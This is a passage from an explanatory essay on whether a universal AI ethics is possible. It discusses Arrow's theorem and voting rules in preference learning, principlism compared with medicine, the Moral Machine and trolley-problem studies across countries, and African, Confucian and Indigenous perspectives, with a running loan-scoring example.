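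- The central bank ranks them S, T, P.
- The consumers' association ranks them T, P, S.

They decide to vote on each pair. Privacy beats safety by two votes to one, because only the central bank prefers safety. Safety beats transparency by two to one, because only the consumers' association prefers transparency. Yet transparency beats privacy by two to one, because the central bank and the consumers' association both prefer it. The majority therefore ranks privacy above safety, safety above transparency, and transparency above privacy.

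This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. It lets whichever party sets the order of votes get its first choice. If the parties first vote between privacy and safety and then put the winner against transparency, transparency wins. If they start with safety and transparency, privacy wins, and if they start with transparency and privacy, safety wins.

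The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem, in its usual modern form, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent ranking for a finite group of at least two people. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
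- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always adopts.

Majority voting on pairs satisfies all four, but it does not always produce a consistent ranking, as the cycle shows.

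Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings works for every combination, but many actual combinations cause no trouble. There are also several ways round the theorem, though each requires giving something up. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that groups can't make rational decisions, as people sometimes assume.

The parties could score each principle from 0 to 10 to show how strongly they prefer it to the others. Suppose the data protection authority gives privacy 10, safety 2 and transparency 0. The central bank gives safety 10, transparency 9 and privacy 0. The consumers' association gives transparency 10, privacy 5 and safety 0. Transparency wins with 19 points, against 15 for privacy and 12 for safety. But adding the scores assumes that ten points mean the same to a central bank as to a consumers' association, and the parties have a reason to exaggerate. The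 assumption is even harder to defend across societies that disagree about what makes something important.

Cycles also become impossible if the rankings are similar enough in structure. With three options and an odd number of voters, none of whom ranks two options equally, it is enough that one option is nobody's last choice. In the example, each principle is somebody's last choice. Suppose the parties instead vote on whether a lender may use no phone records, six months of them or two years of them. A party whose first choice is none or two years will probably rank six months second. If nobody ranks six months last, majority voting will give a consistent result. Negotiators may therefore find it easier to agree on a quantity than on an order of principles.

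The parties could instead agree on a procedure in advance, such as a set order of votes or a tribunal with the final say, and accept whatever it produces. The result would depend partly on the procedure, so the parties would need some other reason to regard it as legitimate.

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to AI itself. Developers train many language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the standard training method in effect combines these judgements by the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. A company may therefore be using a voting rule without having chosen one. The Borda count breaks Arrow's independence condition, because adding or removing one option can change the order of the others.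 It would also give a three-way tie in the example above. Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose such rules deliberately.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Medical principles are also vague and conflicting, yet doctors have worked with them for decades. Mittelstadt argues that they could do so because medicine has four features that AI development lacks: a common aim backed by legal duties, a long professional history, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and real accountability.

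Doctors disagree about what health is, but they broadly share the aim of promoting their patients' health. The law supports this aim by making the doctor a fiduciary. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that a fiduciary has expertise the other person lacks and could take advantage of them, so the fiduciary owes them loyalty and faces legal consequences for breaching it. Lawyers and investment advisers have similar duties to their clients. AI companies owe their duties mainly to shareholders, so, in Mittelstadt's view, ethical decisions in AI become a competition between interests instead of a cooperative search for what is best for the patient, as in medicine.

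*Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes designing conversational agents as fiduciaries, which might close part of this gap for an AI assistant that serves one user. This would be harder for a credit score, because the scoring company's customer is the lender, the person most affected is the applicant, and the two often want different things.

Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, focused on professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Respect for patients' own choices became more important later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the exposure of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. Doctors often see what their treatments do, but AI developers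 are further from the people they affect, and an engineer may never learn who was refused a loan.

Medicine and AI also differ in their methods for applying principles. Doctors usually follow precedents and hospital policies that already take the four principles into account, rather than reasoning directly from the principles themselves. Ethics committees and professional boards deal with the difficult cases. AI has methods for bringing values into design, such as consulting the people a system will affect, but Mittelstadt found that researchers had tried them mostly in universities. These methods get values discussed, but they can't guarantee that the finished product reflects them.

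The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. Most software engineers need no licence, so a professional association can do little more than expel them. Blanchard and colleagues report a study of whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, affected decisions in software development. Students and professionals who had read the code did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis in which codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

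The argument applies better to some uses of AI than to others. Lending has long had more legal accountability than most fields, and Mittelstadt wrote before the EU's AI Act. But evidence from finance supports his point about incentives. Kurshan and colleagues found that banks concentrated their ethics work on regulated and highly visible models. Teams that used a fairness technique had to justify it against all the alternatives, so some avoided such techniques when no rule clearly required them. Vagueness adds to the difficulty. In *Ethics of AI*, Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021) reviewed 27 studies and identified vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge as significant obstacles to putting AI ethics into practice.

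If Mittelstadt is right, much of the problem is institutional. Governments could license developers of high-risk systems, as he recommends, and require independent audits. This would create bodies with the authority to decide which definition of fairness a developer should use and to learn from earlier cases, although licensing and audits would not themselves settle that question. The lack of such institutions helps explain why published principles have had little effect on practice, but it is much weaker evidence that societies could never agree on how to apply them.

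### Is this just the normal work of ethics?

Defenders of principlism would say that applied ethics consists of specifying and weighing principles, and that needing to do this is no defect. According to Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress concede to their critics that the four principles, on their own, do little more than classify moral considerations. But they reply that nobody has to decide from the principles alone. A doctor already has moral intuitions, widely shared norms, the law and the standards of the profession. She adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together, a process called reflective equilibrium. Beauchamp and Childress expect that repeated experience with similar cases will gradually turn different interpretations into a stable consensus.

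Some philosophers regard the lack of a fixed ranking as an advantage. Autonomy was often ranked first among the four principles early on. Raanan Gillon, whom Braus quotes, is glad that principlists have largely stopped doing this, because it would have imposed an Anglo-American preference on cultures that emphasize family and community more. On this view, a framework for many societies should list common principles and leave their weights open. Such a framework would be easier to accept, but it would not be fully universal, because it would have no shared way to resolve conflicts between principles.

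*What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* responds to Mittelstadt by arguing that the four principles come from a common morality, not from medicine in particular, and so apply equally to AI. They probably do, since it is reasonable to ask whether a loan system harms people or treats them unjustly. But this mostly doesn't address Mittelstadt's objection that AI lacks the institutions that made the principles useful in medicine.

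A more serious difficulty is that two people can follow the method correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Bernard Gert, K. Danner Clouser and Charles Culver, whom Annoni discusses, complained that principlism has no impartial test for choosing between the two conclusions. Annoni thinks that Beauchamp and Childress never answered this. A doctor who decides to withhold information from a patient interprets the principle, weighs the reasons and judges her conduct herself. Similarly, the medical profession mostly drafted and approved the recent revision of the World Medical Association's code of ethics, which governs doctors. The loan company would likewise have an interest in choosing the definition of fairness that is cheapest to meet.

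Gert and his colleagues proposed a test in which a person describes a case using only morally relevant features that everyone can understand, then considers what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of act was allowed. The act is justified if all moral agents would favour allowing it, and unjustified if none would. The test is useful for judging a lender that reads text messages without telling applicants, since few people would want everyone to know that lenders may do this. It is less useful for call records that an applicant agrees to share, because some people would favour allowing that and others would not, so the practice counts as controversial under the test. The test can expose an interested party's excuses, but it does not settle sincere disagreements.

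Other philosophers would add a tie-breaker. Braus proposes replacing beneficence with compassion, a principle that requires people to reduce unnecessary suffering as much as possible, and using it to settle conflicts between the other three principles. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that specification and balancing both depend on a view of what is good for people, so principlism needs an account of well-being. Either addition would give clearer answers, but people would have to accept it first, and they disagree about what suffering and well-being are.

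### Starting from tensions

Whittlestone and colleagues suggest that AI ethics should concentrate on the conflicts themselves. They use the word "tension" for any conflict between important values or goals in which it appears necessary to give up one to achieve the other. They name four that they consider central:

- using data to improve services, and respecting people's privacy and autonomy
- making decisions more accurate, and treating people fairly and equally
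- personalising services, and maintaining solidarity between citizens
- making life more convenient through automation, and protecting self-actualisation and dignity.

One example is the Royal Free, a British hospital trust that worked with the AI company DeepMind to detect acute kidney injury earlier. In that project, the privacy of patients' records conflicted with the prospect of better diagnosis. Studying several such cases could show which features matter, such as whether patients knew their data was being used, and regulators could then write those features into standards. This approach is closer to how medicine developed its rules than drafting another list of principles would be.

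The right response to a tension between two values depends on whether it is a strict trade-off or a result of present circumstances. In a strict trade-off, more of one value always means less of the other, so people have to choose. Whittlestone and colleagues think this choice calls for a political process with extensive public involvement. A cost-benefit calculation can help but is not enough, because value judgements are often hidden in its numbers. When the tension comes from current technology or institutions, research may find a way to get more of both values.

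The loan system has both kinds of tension. As long as default rates are unequal and predictions are imperfect, no engineer can make every measure of fairness equal, so that trade-off is strict. The conflict between privacy and checking for discrimination is partly practical, because a trusted third party could hold the data on ethnicity, test the system and tell the company only the results. Waiting for better solutions can also do harm, since a trader refused a loan in the meantime may have to borrow from a moneylender.

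The proposal clarifies what people disagree about and prevents them from treating a technical problem as a clash of values, but it does not settle how to choose when the trade-off is strict. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest, for example, that more individualist cultures may give privacy more weight than collectivist ones. If so, consulting the public in each of the company's markets could produce different answers to the same question.

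## How much do moral judgements about AI differ between societies?

If the loan company consulted the public in each of its markets, the answers would differ only to the extent that people weigh the same considerations differently. Researchers can measure this by asking people in many countries to decide the same cases. The largest study of this kind is about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. These cases are very different from lending, but they show how moral judgements can differ between countries.

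### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Its website, launched in 2016 and eventually available in ten languages, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

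The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned who was in danger: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The other three concerned the situation: passengers or pedestrians, legal or illegal crossing, and staying on course or swerving. Each session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. Because the website varied the factors at random, the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately.

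They reported each influence as an average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that visitors spared the younger group minus the probability that they spared the older one, averaged over everything else that varied between the dilemmas. An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 that visitors always spared the younger group. The effect was 0.49. Visitors had to spare one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means that they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time.

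The figure describes decisions, so it does not mean that 49 percent of people favour the young. It could arise, for example, if everyone spares the young three times in four, or if three-quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other preferences were slight. For example, about 53 decisions in 100 favoured staying on course, an effect of 0.06.

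Awad and colleagues compared these results with the rules that the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017, which they describe as the first official guidelines on such choices. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as most visitors did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. This conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the experiment. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. They do not conclude that governments should let cars favour children.

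Ng and Kasneci (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that visitors from all 117 countries ranked on the experiment's results website favoured the young on balance. The commission's rule therefore goes against public choices almost everywhere, very likely including Germany, so this is probably not a clash between German values and foreign ones.

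### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine effects for each. They re-expressed each effect as a distance from the average country, in standard deviations. A program then merged the two most similar countries, and went on merging countries and groups until all of them formed one tree. The tree has three main branches:

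- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. Its visitors had the strongest preference for letting the car stay on course.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its visitors had weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of high status.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, France, and some places with a history of French rule. Its visitors had stronger preferences for sparing the young, people of high status, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

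All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, to about the same degree.

Some of the variation correlates with countries' culture, rule of law and economic inequality. Visitors from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the larger group, while those from collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, had a weaker preference for saving the young. A one-standard-deviation increase in a country's rule-of-law score was associated with a 3.4-percentage-point increase in sparing people who crossed legally. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest that this link may come partly from the sample, because high-status people are probably overrepresented among visitors from unequal countries.

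The clusters are easy to over-interpret. Measuring every effect in standard deviations gave all nine factors equal influence on the clusters, even those that varied little between countries. The effect for staying on course ranged only from about 0 to 0.09 across countries, while the effect for sparing humans over pets ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. A country with 101 respondents also counted as much as one with 448,125.

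The researchers checked their method by cutting the tree into nine groups and comparing them with an established map of nine cultural regions. About 59 percent of countries belonged to the most common region in their group, which is far better than chance. There were still many exceptions, and one group contained France, Morocco, Mongolia and Slovakia.

### What happens when people can choose equal treatment

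Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or sex, because every dilemma made them pick a group. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of the 2,352 who passed attention checks. Some participants, chosen at random, had to decide whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse, and 87.7 percent chose to save women. The others could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 percent did.

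Equal treatment was also the most common answer for age, at about 80 percent. In a further study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. Nearly 90 percent chose the car whose decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over one whose decisions also depended on age, gender and status.

In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options said that the car would kill somebody, but the third said only that it would treat lives equally. They argued that the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, on 843 other Americans. Equal treatment remained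 the clear favourite for gender, fitness and status. But on half of the questions the share choosing it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also reported new data from the Moral Machine. After judging the dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each factor to show how far they favoured one side, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. More than 585,000 people adjusted at least one slider. Their settings confirmed the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding. For gender, fitness, passengers and swerving, the most common position was the midpoint. The results of the two methods clearly differed only for social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly set the slider to equal treatment.

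| Factor | Choices in the dilemmas | Most common slider position | Share choosing equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | strongly favoured the young | towards the young | about 80% (first wording) |
| Gender | slightly favoured women | equal | 97.9% (first wording), 92.6% (second) |
| Fitness | slightly favoured the fit | equal | 88.8% (second wording) |
| Social status | favoured high status | equal | 84.7% (second wording) |
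| Obeying the law | favoured the law-abiding | towards the law-abiding | under half (second wording) |

The sliders may also have pulled answers towards each visitor's earlier choices, because the website used those choices to set the starting positions. Still, each method indicates that few people want cars to discriminate by gender, fitness or status. The differences between clusters on those three factors are therefore weak evidence that societies want different rules.

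Age is harder, because the answer depends on how researchers ask. "Equal treatment" can also mean several things, such as a car ignoring age and saving the larger group, or tossing a coin between one person and five. Since Bigman and Gray's respondents were all American or British, their studies cannot show whether the Eastern and Southern clusters would still differ from the Western one if everyone could choose equal treatment.

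### The trolley problem in 42 countries

The same website also offered three older thought experiments, in which a person makes the choice instead of a car. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people. In each case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man intervenes:

- In Switch, he can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
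- In Loop, he can divert it onto a side track that leads back to the five. It will kill one person there, whose body will stop it.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into its path. This will kill that person and save the five.

In Switch, the one death is a side effect of saving the five. In Footbridge, it is the means of saving them, and the man has to use force against the victim. Loop falls in between, because the man uses no force but the victim's body stops the boxcar.

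On average across countries, 81 percent of people endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues think that such a regular pattern reflects basic features of human thinking, and that cultural norms aren't needed to explain it.

Support for sacrifice, however, varied considerably between countries. People in China and Japan endorsed it much less than people in the United States. Earlier researchers often compared these countries, which may have exaggerated the difference between East and West, because the United States is near the top of the Western range and China and Japan are near the bottom of the Asian one. The gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones. Chance would produce the opposite pattern, so culture probably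 affects how people judge Footbridge.

Support for sacrificing one person to save five was higher in countries with more relational mobility (how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones). The correlation was 0.67 for the Switch dilemma, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that reputation may explain this. Other research has found that people trust someone less if he endorses the sacrifice. Where friends are hard to replace, people have more reason to avoid expressing such opinions, and may stop holding them.

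The explanation based on reputation is uncertain. Claessens and colleagues criticised it, and Awad and colleagues conceded in the title of their response that Footbridge may be the only case in which endorsing the sacrifice sends a bad signal. If so, reputation cannot easily explain why the correlation is just as high for Switch.

### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

Neither study used a representative sample. About 70 percent of the Moral Machine's respondents were men, and most had a university education and were in their twenties or thirties. Of the roughly 20,000 people in the trolley study who answered questions about themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. They also leaned left and were mostly not religious.

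Awad and colleagues reweighted the US data from the Moral Machine to match the census on age, gender, income and education, and the strongest effects hardly changed. But reweighting is reliable only if people who visit such a website think like others of the same age, gender, income and education. The researchers also did not reweight the data for the other 129 countries.

It is unclear which way this biases the comparison between countries. Young graduates who spend time online may resemble each other across borders more than they resemble their compatriots, in which case the studies understate how much societies differ. But internet users may be a more select group in a poor country than in a rich one, and then some apparent cultural differences would really be differences in who answered. The order of the trolley cases is better supported, because an earlier survey with large random samples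 in the United States, China and Russia also found that people accept the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Loop.

The dilemmas are also unrealistic. Visitors knew for certain who would die and whether each victim was a child, an athlete or an executive, all of which a real car would have to estimate. Nobody knows how often real cars will face such choices. Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule beforehand even if the cases are extremely rare. They also note that cars will more often have to distribute a risk of harm, for example between a passenger and a cyclist, than choose who dies. People who would spare a child from certain death might not want a car to shift a small risk from every child to every pensioner it passes. The loan system also works with probabilities, so its designers can learn little from choices between certain deaths.

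### Differences of direction and differences of strength

In these two studies, societies differ mostly in how strongly they favour an option, rather than in which option most people favour. According to Ng and Kasneci, all 117 ranked countries favoured the larger group, the young and people of high status on balance. Awad and colleagues found a preference for sparing women in nearly all countries, so a few may lean the other way.

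Countries often differ only modestly in the strength of their preferences. The effect for sparing the young ran from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means that visitors spared the younger group in about 70 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the country. Rescaling can make such gaps look dramatic. The experiment's results website scores each country from 0, for the weakest preference of any country, to 1, for the strongest. On sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0. Japanese visitors still spared the larger group about seven times in ten, because even the weakest effect was around 0.4.

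People within a country disagreed with each other more than the national averages differed. If 75 percent of a country's decisions spared the young, the other 25 percent spared older people. Other features of the dilemmas, such as who was crossing illegally, will explain some of that 25 percent, but probably not all of it.

This disagreement exists within groups such as men, women, believers and non-believers, as well as between them. Awad and colleagues examined age, gender, education, income, politics and religion among 492,921 visitors who gave these details. None of the six shifted any preference by as much as 0.1, and none reversed one. For example, men preferred to spare female characters, though less strongly than women did. A single national rule for self-driving cars would therefore also overrule many citizens, a problem people usually associate with a global rule.

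Differences in strength can still lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that 90 percent of people in one country and 60 percent in another think lenders may use call records if the applicant agrees. Both countries would allow it if they followed the majority. If the figures were 55 and 45 percent, the gap would be smaller but the countries would adopt opposite rules. This happened in the Footbridge case, where support for the sacrifice averaged 51 percent but varied widely. Majorities endorsed it in some countries and rejected it in others, although all 42 countries ranked the three cases in the same order.

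Similarly, when privacy conflicts with wider access to credit, a country that gives privacy only slightly more weight may ban a product that another country welcomes.

### Moral rules that many societies share

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Almost every judgement they found was favourable, and the examples came from all over the world.

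This is good evidence that societies have some morals in common, but weaker evidence that they would decide cases alike, because the seven kinds of cooperation can conflict. A loan officer whose cousin applies for credit has a reason to help a relative and a reason to treat all applicants fairly. Nearly everyone might agree that helping relatives and being fair are both good and still disagree about whether he should approve the loan.

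Awad and colleagues' trolley study gives three examples of other shared rules that vary in their details. Every culture prohibits some kinds of homicide, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation. Most people judge accidental wrongs less harshly than deliberate ones, but the distinction matters less in some places and disappears in some small-scale societies. In economic games, most people everywhere avoid being purely selfish, but their expectations of what is fair differ. Published AI principles show a similar pattern, with agreement widest on general rules and narrower on specific questions.

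### Asking people about AI itself

Researchers can also survey people directly about AI, but differences between countries may mean little when the sample is small. In *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*, Eryilmaz (2026) surveyed 127 people in 11 European countries, including Türkiye, through professional computing societies. More than half were aged 18 to 24, and over a third worked in technology. Respondents in Norway agreed most strongly that AI degrades human emotional experience, and those in Italy and Austria agreed least. Respondents in Türkiye and Italy were the most likely to think that AI balances transparency with privacy, and those in England and Germany were the least likely.

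With about a dozen people per country, a few individuals can create a national difference. Eryilmaz reports that country accounted for 12.5 percent of the variation in answers about emotional harm and 11.3 percent in those about accountability, among the largest country effects. But dividing 127 people into 11 groups at random would be expected to account for about 8 percent of the variation. Even without allowing for chance, nearly nine-tenths of the variation was between people in the same country. Profession accounted for less than country did, at 5.6 percent for accountability.

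Many of the survey's statements also concern facts. A German who doubts that AI protects privacy and an Italian who thinks it does may value privacy equally and differ only about how well current systems work. To find out whether they disagree morally, a researcher would have to describe the same system to both, such as one that approves more loans by reading call records, and ask whether a lender should be allowed to use it. Putting that question to representative samples in each country would then show how far the public disagrees about allowing the system.

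### Preferences are not yet ethics

Even a perfect survey would establish only what people prefer, not what is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) use the Moral Machine to illustrate this gap in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They don't object to it as a summary of cultural preferences. But someone who programs a car to follow those preferences because they are popular is inferring what is right from what people want, and that inference is invalid.

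If a culture places less value on the lives of an ethnic minority, a self-driving car built on that culture's preferences would share the bias. The designers could avoid this by leaving ethnicity out of the dilemmas, but that would be an ethical choice of their own, and the results would no longer describe the culture accurately. The actual data contain similar problems. Visitors to the Moral Machine were less likely to spare a lone criminal than a lone dog, a preference few governments would write into law.

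The issue becomes practical when developers use such data to judge AI systems. Ng and Kasneci gave four language models 57,600 decisions in which a robot had to choose whom to help first, with prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They checked whether the models favoured larger groups, younger people and people of high status more in the countries where the Moral Machine had found stronger preferences for them. The overall match was 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. In nearly half of the results on group size, a model gave identical answers for all four countries.

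The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may match national preferences better, but a closer match would not always be an improvement. In one scenario, a robot must choose between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need rehabilitation. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, yet most asked for equality when they could set a slider. A robot that copied those dilemma choices would follow a preference that many of the same people rejected. Ng and Kasneci therefore treat the national preferences as a description to compare models against, and do not claim that a robot ought to follow them.

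## Does cultural difference show that a universal ethics for AI is impossible?

In the car and trolley experiments, everyone judged the same cases, and countries differed mostly in how strongly they favoured an option. Critics of a universal framework also make the deeper argument that people in different moral traditions may mean different things by the same word, so "Should a loan system respect privacy?" may not be the same question in Lagos, Seoul and Frankfurt. People everywhere could then sign a framework without agreeing on any of its content. African, Confucian and Indigenous writers all provide material for this argument, though writers within each tradition also disagree with one another.

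### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is an African ethical tradition whose best-known statement is the proverb "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, people become persons in the full sense through their relationships and must actively work for harmony with others. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, notes that ubuntu is therefore more about duties than rights.

Sabelo Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that AI developers have relied on a Western view of personhood as rationality. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, he concludes that the harms of automated decisions are essentially violations of relational personhood. On this view, fairness depends partly on how people build a system. In an interview quoted in the Center's *Q&A* (2020), he said that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine.

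Ubuntu can also change what privacy requires. Reviglio and Alunge (2020) argue in *I Am Datafied Because We Are Datafied* that it strengthens the idea of group privacy, which holds that a group, as well as each member, has an interest in information about the group. On that view, a market trader's consent is probably not enough for a lender to use her call records, since they also concern the people she called. Yet ubuntu can support more disclosure too, since a community that values openness among its members might expect a savings group to see each member's score. Ugar goes further in *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction*, drawing on care, dignity and beneficence to contest privacy, autonomy and human rights as the guiding principles for collecting data.

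Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, apply ubuntu to autonomy and justice. They favour a relational autonomy, in which the community helps a person to choose well, over one that mainly protects her from interference. They think justice requires specific measures to include peoples whose resources powered earlier industrial revolutions and now power AI. A lender could have equal error rates across groups and still fail this standard of justice if all the profits went abroad.

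African scholars disagree about how much ubuntu can contribute. Yilma argues that it is too vague to guide a developer and does not represent the whole continent. He examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found ideas resembling ubuntu only in Benin's, which does not use the word. Jimoh (2024), in *The quest for information privacy in Africa*, replies to an earlier version of the claim that ubuntu is mainly southern African by listing similar concepts under other names, such as *ebi* among the Yoruba of Nigeria. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticises many texts for asserting ubuntu's promise without showing how it would change an ethical analysis.

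They also disagree about where privacy came from. Makulilo (2016), in *A Person Is a Person through Other Persons*, rejects the claim that Africans do not value privacy but considers the concept a Western import. Jimoh thinks it is older, pointing out that walls separated families' rooms in a traditional Yoruba compound and that the Yoruba sent coded messages made of objects, which outsiders could not read. These practices show that people kept some things from others, but not that anyone claimed a right to control information about themselves.

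Makulilo also gives reasons to doubt that privacy depends on individualism. Most privacy law dates from the second half of the twentieth century, long after individualism arose. The United States is often considered the most individualistic society, yet it had no general federal data protection law when he wrote, and opponents of such laws there appealed to individual economic liberty.

### Confucian and Indigenous views

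Confucian ethics also defines people by their relationships, particularly by roles such as parent, child or official, each with its own duties. In the *Analects*, a governor praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that in his village, upright fathers and sons cover up for each other. One could argue from this that privacy protects close relationships, above all within the family. A lending app that read a father's messages to his son could then be wrong because it harmed their relationship, even if the son had agreed to it.

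Confucians have interpreted their tradition in conflicting ways since its early history. *Confucian Social Philosophy Between Self and Family*, for example, treats the family as a public institution, which makes it harder to use the family as the model of a private sphere.

Confucian ideas also affect accountability. An ethics of roles would judge a loan officer by what someone in that position owes to borrowers, as well as by whether he followed the rules. Zhu (2023) criticises the dominant approaches to AI ethics as individualistic and rule-based, and says they work poorly across the varied situations in which people use AI. He draws on *Just Hierarchy*, in which Daniel Bell and Pei Wang defend some kinds of hierarchy. If they are right, an unequal relationship can be fair, so equal treatment is not always the test of fairness.

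Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should control data about their members, lands and knowledge. Oguine and colleagues cite a 2020 position paper in which Māori, Aboriginal and Native American communities base AI governance on accountability to land, ancestors and future generations. By that standard, a company that owed explanations only to its customers and regulators would be accountable to too few parties. Tiribelli argues in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (2026) that mainstream AI ethics relies on Western ideas of personhood and so fails to address harms to Indigenous peoples.

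These peoples hold different doctrines. Coeckelbergh mentions the Whanganui River, which New Zealand recognises as a legal person because of the Māori view that all life is interconnected, and Inuit cultures that respect the animals they hunt as spiritual beings. Data sovereignty, the principle that a community controls its data, also does not settle who speaks for a people. For example, it does not determine who should prevail if a Māori trader wants a lender to use her records and her tribe's leaders object.

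### Fourteen experts in ten countries

Oguine and colleagues interviewed people with expertise in AI and close knowledge of a particular culture to find out how such differences appear in practice. Of the 62 suitable people they identified, 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Three of the 14 were from Bangladesh, two each from New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each from France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, the United States and Zambia.

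Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers asked participants to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context". They then asked open questions about the risks of AI and how to govern it, and grouped the answers into themes.

Participants tended to describe privacy as collective. One explained that people in Māori culture talk about "us" rather than "I", and another comment was that privacy laws recognise only the individual. Participants valued transparency more as a way to build trust and hold someone accountable than as technical disclosure. In one example, farmers became uncomfortable about sharing their data when nobody could tell them how an AI system predicted rain. Participants linked fairness to access and representation. As one put it, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it".

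A few interviews can refute the claim that every informed person understands these words in the same way, but they can't show how common each interpretation is or that one country differs from another. Oguine and colleagues say that their findings are not meant to be generalised and that the participants do not represent their cultures. No participant came from East Asia, so the study provides little evidence about Confucian societies. The researchers also asked for definitions based on culture, which may have encouraged people to emphasise what was distinctive. The paper attributes the Māori quotation to a participant it lists as Bangladeshi, so readers can't safely match every remark to a country.

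Some Western organisations' principles also tie transparency to audits or define fairness as opportunity for everyone, so the meanings reported in the interviews are not exclusive to the places participants came from. The interviews are therefore better evidence that "transparency" and "fairness" are ambiguous than that each culture has its own definition of them. Oguine and colleagues also report that participants did not reject the values themselves.

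### Why difference does not prove relativism

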